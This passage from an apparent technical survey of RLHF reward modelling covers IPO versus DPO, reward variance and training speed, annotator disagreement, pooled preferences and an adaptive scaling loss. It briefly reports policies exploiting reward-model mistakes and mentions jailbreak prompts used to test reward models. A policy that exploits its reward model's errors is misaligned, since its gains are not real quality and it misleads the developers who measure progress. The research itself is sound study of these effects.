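Dividing by the group's standard deviation does clear harm when outcomes are random, as *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows for models that predict probabilities. Suppose an event happens 80% of the time, the policy's forecasts cluster around 80%, and the reward is based on squared error. When the event happens, the higher forecasts in the group earn slightly more than the lower ones. When it doesn't, they earn less, and the gap is about four times as large. The two effects cancel because the first case is four times as common, so the forecasts stay near 80%.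 Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size, so the more common case has the larger total effect and training pushes the forecasts above 80%.

It is unclear how far any of this applies to human preferences. A checker's rewards are 0 or 1 on every prompt, so there are no differences in noise scale for the division to remove. Liu et al. and Ge et al. also left out the KL penalty, and Ge et al. list RLHF as future work. With a learned reward model, the division might help by removing differences in noise or hurt by removing differences in value, and experiments with 0/1 rewards can't show which effect is larger.

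### Near-certain preferences

The Bradley-Terry scale causes another problem when raters nearly always agree. The fitted reward gap is the log-odds of the choice, which is 2.9 at 95% agreement, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%, and has no upper limit. Moving from 99% to 99.9% widens the gap as much as moving from 50% to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest this may be undesirable, and it has no obvious benefit.

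If raters always prefer A to B, the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. The optimal policy then gives B zero probability, whatever the value of β, because a finite KL penalty can't offset an infinite reward gap.

A small group of raters often agrees unanimously, even though people in general rarely do. If 80% of people prefer A, three raters will all choose it about half the time. Most pairs get only one rater, whose choice always counts as unanimous. With enough training and a flexible enough model, DPO could drive the probability of the losing response towards zero based on that one person's choice.

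Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF is less affected because its reward model is underfitted. Developers regularise the reward model, so its gaps stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. Stopping training early also helps, but then the strength of the regularisation depends on when training stops as well as on β.

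Their remedy changes the objective. Standard RLHF in effect maximises the log-odds of winning a comparison. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) maximises the probability of winning, which can't exceed 1, minus the usual KL penalty. For a pair in which the rater chose A, define

h = log(π(A) / ref(A)) − log(π(B) / ref(B)).

The IPO loss is

loss = (h − 1 / (2β))².

DPO's implicit reward gap is β × h, so IPO's target corresponds to an implicit gap of one half on every labelled pair. Unlike the DPO loss, the IPO loss rises again once the gap exceeds one half.

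When labels for the same pair disagree, the targets average out. If a share p of raters choose A, and nothing else constrains the pair, the loss is lowest where β × h = p − 1/2:

| Share choosing A | Bradley-Terry gap | IPO gap (β × h) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.45 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.50 |

The columns have different units, so only their shapes can be compared. If every annotator prefers A and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the IPO policy produces A with probability σ(0.5 / β). This is 0.99 at β = 0.1, 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10, so β again controls how far the policy moves from the reference model. DPO would give 1 in all three cases.

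Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on toy problems with three possible actions and no language model. In one dataset, each pair appeared once, and one action won both of its comparisons. DPO put all the probability on that action at every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as β grew. In another test, one action never won, and DPO drove its probability to zero.

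IPO has limits too. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. With IPO, as with DPO, both could fall far below their reference values, and the lost probability could go to responses that nobody rated, without changing the loss.

IPO doesn't fix unequal noise either. In the two-prompt example, raters choose A 88% and 62% of the time, so IPO learns gaps of 0.38 and 0.12. The first is still about three times the second, compared with four times under the Bradley-Terry model. IPO caps the gap, but it gives every label the same target, whether the rater found the choice obvious or was almost guessing.

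### Small gaps make training slow

Gaps that are too small also slow training. Razin and colleagues study reward variance, which measures how much the reward varies among the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared reward gap between two such responses. In the two-prompt example, it is 1 for the first prompt and 0.06 for the second, and this sixteenfold difference comes entirely from the raters' noise.

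Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences in reward. If all likely responses earn nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that it also can't grow quickly, because the higher derivatives are small. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower bound ten times larger.

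Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so an accurate reward model can still have gaps too small to train the policy quickly. Razin and colleagues construct two extreme reward models for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response. One ranks all responses correctly but gives them almost identical rewards, and training with it can take arbitrarily long. The other gives a high reward to one good response and ranks nearly all other pairs wrongly, yet the policy improves quickly.

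They then tested the idea with the language model Pythia-2.8B. A strong reward model, ArmoRM, served as the true reward, so they could measure real improvement without human raters. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, using different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. For a sixth, they multiplied the true reward by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt. Before training the policy, they put each model's rewards on a common overall scale, so that differences in variance wouldn't merely reflect the choice of units.

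| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| 75% | 0.62 | 66% | 73% |
| 50% | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| 25% | 0.44 | 62% | 75% |
| 0% | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken true reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the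 highest, at 0.94.

The negative correlations come from only six models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so they shouldn't be taken as a general rule. Accuracy also matters more as training goes on. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall as the policy exploited the model's mistakes. More accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

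The shrunken reward is an extreme version of the two-prompt example, with scales that differ by a factor of 1,000. Razin and colleagues treat the shrinking as a matter of training speed, but it also changes where training ends up. On an affected prompt, a reward gap of 1 becomes 0.001. With their KL coefficient of 0.05, even the optimal policy then shifts the odds between the two responses by only about 2%, and longer training could not make up for that.

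GRPO's division should largely undo this kind of shrinking, since the factor of 0.001 cancels within each prompt. Razin and colleagues ran the experiment with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other sampled responses but does not divide. They repeated a different experiment with GRPO, pairing several language models with publicly available reward models. As with RLOO, the best reward model depended on the language model being trained.

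The RLOO version of that experiment also shows that large reward gaps are not enough to raise the true reward. The public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every language model, and policies trained with it made the largest gains in the reward it assigned. But it was inaccurate, and those gains did not carry over to the true reward.

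## What strength of preference means, and what human data show

A reward gap of 2 moves the policy further than a gap of 0.5, so it matters what the size of the gap means. "Strength of preference" can mean how often people choose A over B, how much better A is, or how much better a rater says it is. The Bradley-Terry model is fitted to how often people choose each response, and RLHF then uses the resulting reward gap as if it were a difference in value.

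The share of raters who prefer a response can be a poor measure of how much better it is. If A is a copy of B with one typo corrected, nearly everyone will choose A, although it is barely better. If A recommends surgery for a serious illness and B recommends medication, raters may split evenly even when one treatment is far more likely to save the patient. From these choices, the Bradley-Terry model assigns a large reward gap to the first pair and no gap to the second.

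Stated ratings can differ from choice frequency too. Sometimes one annotator calls A significantly better and another calls B significantly better. Their choices together look like a tie, although both annotators have a strong preference. Ratings are also hard to compare across annotators, because one person's "significantly" may be another's "slightly".

### Choice frequency as a measure of strength

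People choose more consistently when the difference between two options is larger. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) calls this perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. It holds when people judge which light is brighter, and also when there is no right answer, as with favourite colours. In 1951 Mosteller and Nogee found it in decisions about bets. They used the bets that people accepted about half the time to estimate the utility of different sums of money, then looked at the remaining bets. The better a bet was by these estimates, the more often people took it.

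Frequency also has an ethical appeal because it counts every rater equally. Adding up differences in value requires a common unit for different people's gains and losses and gives the most weight to those who feel most strongly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) warns that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

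But the psychological finding is about comparisons of one kind, such as lights that differ only in brightness, so it doesn't imply that 80% agreement means the same difference in value for a poem as for a tax question. Without assumptions about the noise, how often people choose an option doesn't even show whether it is better on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the example of someone whose appetite for risk varies and who chooses between 1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. This person takes the sure amount 60% of the time. On those occasions the gamble is worse by at most 0.83 units of utility, while on the others it is better by up to 2.31. On average, the gamble is better by 0.05.

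That average depends on a convention, since the example sets the utility of the sure amount at 1 whatever the person's mood. Some such convention is necessary, and choices alone can't determine which one to use.

### Similar options are easier to compare

An old example, often credited to L. J. Savage, shows why noise should vary from pair to pair. A child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child prefers it to the first bicycle, but still can't decide between it and the pony. A model with one fixed noise scale can't produce this pattern. If the plain bicycle and the pony are equally good, and the bell makes the child choose the new bicycle over the plain one every time, the child should also choose the new bicycle over the pony every time.

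*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) reviews experiments with the same pattern. In 1969 Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan to pick the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85% of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. These rates correspond to log-odds of 1.73 and 0.71. The difference in area was the same in both pairs, so under a logistic model the noise scale would be about 2.4 times larger for the dissimilar pair.

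The inmates split evenly between the two smaller rectangles, but a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of choices from all three pairs would predict that 57% pick the dissimilar one over the similar one. The similar rectangle gets a lower reward because it loses so often to a slightly larger version of itself. The same could happen to a good answer that raters often compare with a slightly improved copy.

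The effect found with shapes also appears in choices between lotteries and between mating calls. In an experiment with 21 Caltech students, researchers adjusted two lotteries until each student found them about equally good, then added a third that was plainly better than one of the two. Students chose the third lottery over that one 95% of the time, but over the other only 78% of the time. Female túngara frogs, which choose mates by their calls, preferred call B to A in 63% of trials and A to C in 84%, but B to C in only 69%.

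Shared uncertainty is one likely cause. A child who misjudges how much fun cycling will be makes the same mistake about both bicycles, so the error cancels when the child compares them, but not when the child compares a bicycle with a pony. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, propose that, for a given difference in value, options are easier to compare when they share features. They also propose that a comparison is easier when one option comes closer to being better in every respect. Measures of difficulty based on these ideas predicted people's errors and inconsistency in experiments.

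### Dividing the value difference by a distance

The moderate utility model, which Halff proposed in 1976, turns this into a formula:

P(A preferred to B) = F((value of A − value of B) / d(A, B)).

F is any increasing curve with F(x) = 1 − F(−x), such as the logistic function. The distance d(A, B) measures how different the two options are. It is the same in both directions, and the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. When F is logistic, d is a noise scale for each pair. If every distance is 1, the formula reduces to the fixed-scale models that Debreu and others studied in the 1950s. If F is also logistic, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

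One special case shows how a trivial improvement can win every time. Suppose each option is a bundle of features, its value is their total worth, and the distance between two options is the total worth of the features they don't share. Here F(x) = 1/2 + x/2. Suppose also that the bicycle and the pony are each worth 10 and share no features, and that the bell is worth 0.1. The bicycles with and without the bell differ in value by 0.1 and are 0.1 apart, so the ratio is 1 and the child always chooses the one with the bell. The bicycle with the bell and the pony also differ in value by 0.1, but they are 20.1 apart, so the child chooses the bicycle only 50.2% of the time.

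He and Natenzon proved that the model has exactly one testable implication, which they call moderate transitivity. If people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C more often than the lower of those two rates, unless all three rates are equal. This follows from the restriction on distances. The difference in value between A and C is the sum of the differences for A and B and for B and C, while the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the distances for those two pairs. The ratio of value difference to distance for A and C therefore can't fall below the lower of the ratios for the other two pairs.

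Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. The table compares how often they must choose A over C to satisfy different conditions.

| Condition | Choice rate for A over C |
|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | at least 50% |
| Moderate transitivity | more than 60% |
| Strong transitivity | more than 80% |
| Bradley-Terry model | exactly 86% |

Strong transitivity often fails in experiments, while moderate transitivity usually holds. Moderate transitivity is still restrictive, since with five options it allows fewer than one in 17 of the orderings of choice rates that weak transitivity allows.

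This theory of pair-specific noise is more constrained than giving every pair its own arbitrary scale, but researchers can still infer little from choices beyond the order of the values and, sometimes, which of two distances is larger. To get a usable scale for each pair, they have to calculate distance from something observable. The prize and the probability of winning are natural measures for lotteries, but it is much less clear what to measure for two answers from a language model. He and Natenzon say that the mapping has to be settled empirically for each application.

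### Hard comparisons or different people

Most of this evidence pools choices from many people, which allows another explanation. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, takes an example from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, but KitKat over fruit snacks only 61% of the time. Moderate utility would put the two chocolate snacks close together. But four groups of people who never waver would produce the same numbers:

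| Share of people | Fixed ranking |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Nobody here finds any comparison difficult. About two-fifths of people simply like fruit snacks best.

The explanations do make different predictions for some data. Suppose 90% of people choose A over B, 90% choose B over C and 60% choose A over C. If everyone has a fixed ranking, at most 10% rank B above A and at most 10% rank C above B, so at least 80% must prefer A to C. Fixed rankings therefore can't explain the 60%. Si shows that adding noise to each person's choices doesn't explain it either, as long as the noise depends only on that person's values. Majority cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, can arise from differences between people but not from difficulty alone.

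Si tested both explanations on the snack data and on an experiment about which images look alike. In both, differences between people accounted for more of the real choices than difficulty did, even though the explanation based on differences ruled out more randomly generated data. Two experiments don't settle this for every kind of choice. The rectangle choices are also harder to attribute to taste, because area is a fact, though shape could still distort people's judgments differently. The distinction matters to developers because more careful raters would help if a comparison is hard, but not if people want different things.

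### Why annotators disagree

Human preference datasets contain a lot of disagreement about which response is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied individual annotators' labels from two datasets whose earlier releases included only combined labels. In MultiPref, four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, marking one response as slightly or significantly better, or the two as tied. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference in these scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

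They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 of these pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of cause. The main ones were:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
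|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request, read in two valid ways | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |
| Two different styles of refusal | 20% | 0% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%. Sorting the pairs also took judgment, and three of the researchers reached only moderate agreement (Cohen's κ of about 0.6) when they categorised 50 new pairs from each dataset. Still, most of the disagreement between annotators seems to come from differences in what people want. Errors are the exception, because one annotator may miss a mistake that another sees, which is better described as rater noise.

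Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority label for each pair and others on every annotator's label. The table gives the average probability that a model assigned to the response it favoured, on pairs not used in training.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
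|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators see a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Diverging | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences both ways | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

The reward gap carries some information, since it is smaller for ties, but it hardly separates agreed pairs from contested ones. In MultiPref, the models were most confident on the pairs where annotators disagreed most sharply. For the four Bradley-Terry models, the chance that a contested pair got a smaller reward gap than an agreed pair was between 0.44 and 0.49, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

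The Bradley-Terry curve may not be the only cause. These models matched only 65% to 68% of individual labels, so they often couldn't identify which response people would like. That pulls their predictions towards 50% even on pairs where people would agree. Yet two public reward models with 27 and 70 billion parameters separated the MultiPref pairs no better, scoring 0.49 and 0.40.

Reward models that predict a spread as well as an average did somewhat better. One version by Zhang and colleagues scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, with about the same preference accuracy as the Bradley-Terry models. It also had more information to learn from, because its training used ties and the distinction between slight and significant preferences. An earlier method without this extra information scored 0.55 and 0.57, but its preference accuracy on MultiPref fell to 53%.

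### Calibration

The best evidence in favour of Bradley-Terry reward models comes from calibration. A model is calibrated if people choose the favoured response 80% of the time on pairs where it predicts 80%. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues) reported that preference models trained on helpfulness comparisons were well calibrated, and that models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

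The results of Zhang and colleagues let us make a rough check on newer data by comparing a model's average confidence with the share of labels it matches.

| Training data | Average confidence | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 76% | 66% |
| MultiPref, all labels | 65% | 65% |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 73% | 68% |
| HelpSteer2, all labels | 69% | 68% |

Models trained on majority labels are overconfident because their training data records a three-to-one vote as unanimous. Training on every individual label with the standard loss removes nearly all of this overconfidence, without any change to the Bradley-Terry curve.

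But a model can be right on average and still be wrong about particular kinds of pairs. If it predicts 75% for two groups of equal size whose true rates are 95% and 55%, it is perfectly calibrated over the two together. Something like this seems to happen in MultiPref, where the model trained on all labels gives almost the same confidence to agreed and contested pairs. Calibration also tests only choice frequency, so a model could predict every choice rate correctly and still rate the corrected typo above the life-saving treatment.

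### What happens when raters are pooled

A reward model is normally trained without information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, and illustrate it with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose these students are 80% of users and lose 1 unit of value each if the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 50 each. Mentioning the grant is then better by 9.2 units per user on average. But 80% of choices go against mentioning it, so the Bradley-Terry model wrongly scores the answer that leaves it out 1.4 higher. This gap would be the same whether the poorer students gained 5 units or 500.

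Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with enough data, and every pair compared equally often, the learned rewards rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof relies on the fitted model predicting the correct total number of wins for every response. If A has a higher reward than B, the model predicts that A beats every other response more often than B does, and that A beats B more than half the time. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to DPO.

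*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count can pass over an option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote. Suppose 60 raters rank three responses A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote. But B gets 100% against C and 40% against A, so Borda count picks B, whose average vote share is 70% to A's 60%. The Bradley-Terry model also gives B the highest reward, and it predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A.

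Pooling preserves the order of average values if hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. Otherwise the learned order may be wrong, and no other way of processing the comparisons can guarantee the right one, because the same choices are compatible with different average values. Borda count in effect replaces each person's value for a response with that response's percentile among all the responses, so a response that goes from good to life-changing for a few people may not move up their rankings.

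The raters' instructions can be hidden context too. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the combined model.

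They also trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each response, which can partly recover the conflict between criteria that a single reward hides. Scoring responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution penalises those that do badly on either criterion. With the better of two versions, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model.

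### What other answers would reveal

Collecting one comparison each from more anonymous raters wouldn't reveal groups with different preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with two groups of equal size and exactly opposite tastes. Whatever probability one group gives to A over B, the other gives to B over A, so the overall rate is always 50%, whether the groups have strong preferences or none at all.

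Asking people to pick a favourite from three responses can distinguish opposing tastes from indifference. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, with values of −2, 0 and 2 for half the people and 2, 0 and −2 for the other half. Every pairwise vote splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. But when people choose from all three, about 44% pick the short response, 44% the long one and only 12% the medium one, whereas indifferent people would pick each a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from earlier work in econometrics that such choices can identify the full distribution of tastes if rewards are weighted sums of known features, the responses vary enough, and people's tastes are unrelated to the responses they see.

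In a test with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, choices among three options raised preference accuracy for the opposite pair from 52% and 55% to 58% for both. Models that knew each person's type reached 76% and 77%, so results with a realistic dataset fell short of what a theorem shows is possible with unlimited data. Many varied comparisons from each person would also reveal individual tastes, but the number required grows with the number of features in the reward.

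*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) gives three possible explanations for an even split on a single pair: everyone is choosing at random, two camps firmly disagree, or everyone sees a tie that the form doesn't let them report. Asking the same annotators twice separates the first two cases. If two camps firmly disagree, two annotators give conflicting answers half the time, but no one contradicts their own earlier answer. If everyone chooses at random, people contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other. Adding a "tie" or "can't say" option reveals the third case.

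Saravanan and colleagues checked these results only on synthetic data. The method also assumes that a person's second answer is a fresh judgment. An annotator who repeats the first answer from memory would appear to have a firm preference.

### Response times

People usually decide faster when a choice is easy, so decision time is a second signal of the difference in value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a choice is quicker when the person perceives a larger difference at that moment. They prove that, under this assumption, A is at least as good as B on average if, for every cutoff time, at least as many of the choices made within that time are for A as for B. B could be better on average despite being chosen less often only if the few choices of B came from large differences, which would make those choices quick.

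In the gamble example, the quickest choices would all be for the gamble, while most choices overall would be for the sure amount. We then could not infer a preference using the condition, and would infer the wrong one from frequency alone.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show the relative size of differences in value. Suppose people choose A with probability p, where p is above one half. The perceived difference falls below zero with probability 1 − p, so by symmetry it exceeds twice its average with the same probability. Because larger perceived differences produce faster choices, these cases are the fastest (1 − p)/p of all choices of A. The response time at that percentile therefore corresponds to twice the average difference in value, whatever the noise scale.

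This could correct the two-prompt example from the discussion of policy training, where A was better by the same amount on both prompts but raters chose it 88% of the time on one and 62% on the other. The times to compare are the 14th percentile for the first prompt and the 61st for the second. If perceived differences translate into time in the same way on both prompts, these two times will be equal, showing that A is better by the same amount on both.

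That condition is hard to meet when people compare long texts. Raters spend much of the time reading, and a difficult topic may slow them down even when one answer is clearly better. The angle judgments that Xing reanalysed required no reading. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) adds response times to models that help people choose between options with several criteria, but those options are much shorter than a chatbot's answers. To use response times in RLHF, a developer would at least have to record them for each annotator and correct them for the length of the responses.

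## A loss that fits a scale to each pair

The Bradley-Terry loss applies the same scale to every reward gap. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a loss that learns a separate scale for each pair during training, using only ordinary binary labels. The loss is meant to produce small reward gaps where preferences are ambiguous and large ones where the winner is clear.

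For a pair in which the rater chose A, with Δ = r(A) − r(B), the loss is

loss = −τ log σ(Δ / τ) + ρτ.

Each pair has its own scaling factor τ, which training sets to the value between τ0 and τmax that minimizes the loss. The constant ρ is the same for all pairs. The first term always grows with τ, so ρ has to be negative, or the loss would always be smallest at τ0. ρ also has to be greater than −log 2, about −0.69, or the loss would always be smallest at τmax. With τ fixed at 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a constant. Once the reward model is trained, the developer discards the scaling factors and trains the policy on the rewards alone.

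### Deriving the loss from a worst case

The formula comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model to do well under the worst distribution in some neighbourhood of the data. The neighbourhood usually covers the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues instead define one for each pair, and a pair has only two outcomes, so a single number q between 0 and 1 describes it. The distance of q from an even split is

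KL(q) = log 2 − H(q),

where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy. This distance is 0 at q = 1/2 and reaches log 2 at q = 0 or 1. The loss for the pair is the largest value of

−qΔ − τ0 × KL(q), over all q with KL(q) ≤ ρ0.

The worst case is a large q when the reward model has the pair in the wrong order (Δ is negative), and a small q when the order is right. The KL penalty pulls q back towards one half, and ρ0 limits how far it can move away.

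Without the limit, and with τ0 = 1, the maximum is at q = σ(−Δ) and equals −log σ(Δ) − log 2. This is the Bradley-Terry loss minus the constant log 2, so the limit is the only addition.

The usual way to handle such a limit is a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, a price on exceeding it. The expression becomes

−qΔ − (τ0 + λ) × KL(q) + λρ0,

to be maximised over q and minimised over λ. Write τ for τ0 + λ. For a given τ the maximum is at q = σ(−Δ / τ), and its value is

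−τ log σ(Δ / τ) − τ log 2 + (τ − τ0)ρ0.

Dropping the constant τ0ρ0 and writing ρ for ρ0 − log 2 gives the loss at the start of this section. The scaling factor is τ0 plus the Lagrange multiplier for the limit, so it rises above τ0 only when the limit is binding. Hong and colleagues added the upper bound τmax separately from this derivation because the best τ could otherwise be infinite.

The neighbourhood is centred on an even split for every pair, and the loss of Hong and colleagues depends on a pair only through Δ. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead takes the worst case around an estimate of how people would choose on each particular pair, so its loss can treat two pairs differently even if their reward gaps are equal.

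### Computing the scaling factor

The slope of the loss with respect to τ is H(σ(Δ / τ)) + ρ. Its curvature is (Δ / τ)² × σ(Δ / τ) × σ(−Δ / τ) / τ, which is positive unless Δ is exactly zero, so there is a single best τ. Newton's method finds it by repeating the step

new τ = τ − slope / curvature

and moving the result to the nearest bound if it falls outside. With ρ = −0.5 and Δ = 3, for example, τ goes from 1 to 1.76, 2.09 and 2.16, where it has practically converged.

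Each time a pair comes up in training, the algorithm resets τ to 1 and updates it with Newton steps, three in the robot experiments described below and five in the language experiments. It then holds τ fixed and updates the reward model with an ordinary gradient step. Fitting τ adds almost no overhead to training.

### The effect on a known choice rate

To see what the loss is aiming at, suppose that a share p of raters choose A. For any given τ, the gap with the lowest average loss is τ × log(p / (1 − p)), which is τ times the Bradley-Terry gap. Substituting this gap back leaves

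τ × (H(p) + ρ),

a straight line in τ. The best τ is therefore always at one of the bounds. It is τ0 if H(p) is greater than −ρ, meaning that raters are unpredictable, and τmax if H(p) is smaller. This is Proposition 3.1 in the paper.

In one of the settings that Hong and colleagues plot (ρ = −0.5, τ0 = 0.1 and τmax = 5), the switch from one bound to the other comes at a choice rate of about 80%. The last column of the table below shows a variant of the loss, with an illustrative value of ρ0 = 0.1.

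| Share choosing A | Bradley-Terry gap | τ | Adaptive gap | Gap under the quadratic variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 79% | 1.32 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| 81% | 1.45 | 5 | 7.25 | 1.50 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 5 | 14.7 | 7.28 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5 | 23.0 | 14.6 |

The gap grows by a factor of 55 between 79% and 81%. It is hard to see why two extra raters in a hundred should matter so much, and ρ alone determines where the jump occurs.

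The quadratic variant removes the jump. Its loss is

−τ log σ(Δ / τ) + ρ0τ² − τ log 2,

with only a lower bound on τ. The best value is now (log 2 − H(p)) / (2ρ0), or τ0 if that is larger, so τ rises smoothly as raters become more predictable. Hong and colleagues present the missing upper bound as one less number to tune. There is still a ceiling, though, because H(p) can't be negative. With ρ0 = 0.1, τ can never exceed log 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5.

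### The scaling factor is a function of the gap

In practice nobody knows p, and the algorithm has only one label and the current reward gap. The paper's formulas show what it does with them. Inside the bounds, the best τ makes the slope zero, so

H(σ(Δ / τ)) = −ρ.

Only the ratio Δ / τ appears here, and the entropy is the same for a ratio and its negative. The condition therefore fixes the size of the ratio at a constant c, where H(σ(c)) = −ρ, and the best scaling factor is

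τ = |Δ| / c,

moved to the nearest bound if necessary. With ρ = −0.5, c is about 1.39.

We can now put this τ back into the loss and remove it altogether. With the same settings, the loss for a pair is

- −0.1 log σ(10Δ) − 0.05, if the gap is smaller than 0.14 in either direction;
- −0.2Δ if Δ lies between 0.14 and 6.94, and −0.8Δ if it lies between −6.94 and −0.14;
- −5 log σ(Δ / 5) − 2.5, if the gap is larger than 6.94 in either direction.

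This is the same function of Δ for every pair, so a developer could program it directly instead of using Newton's method to fit a separate parameter to each pair. The quadratic variant also reduces to a fixed function of Δ, though without a simple formula. Stopping Newton's method early still gives a fixed function of Δ, since the result depends only on Δ and the starting value of 1.

The next table compares the slopes of the two losses with respect to Δ, which determine how hard training pushes the two rewards apart.

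| Reward gap Δ (chosen minus rejected) | τ | Bradley-Terry slope | Adaptive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2.16 | −0.95 | −0.80 |
| −1 | 0.72 | −0.73 | −0.80 |
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.72 | −0.27 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 2.16 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| 10 | 5.00 | −0.00005 | −0.12 |

The worst-case derivation explains the constant slopes. The slope with respect to Δ is −q, and the limit on KL(q) keeps q between 0.2 and 0.8. Without τmax, the slope could never be weaker than −0.2, and the loss would keep falling at that rate however wide the gap became.

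For pairs in the right order, the adaptive loss pushes the reward gap wider less strongly than the Bradley-Terry loss while the gap is below 1.39 and more strongly above that, so large gaps keep growing. Hong and colleagues describe similar behaviour from a plot of the loss, and interpret it as the loss adapting to ambiguous and clear preferences. But the algorithm's only evidence of ambiguity is the reward model's own gap, so two pairs with the same gap get the same τ, even if raters agree about one and are split over the other.

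The scaling factor τ doesn't depend on which response the rater preferred. If the reward model scores one response much higher than the other, the pair gets a large τ whether or not the rater agrees.

### The new curve and unequal noise

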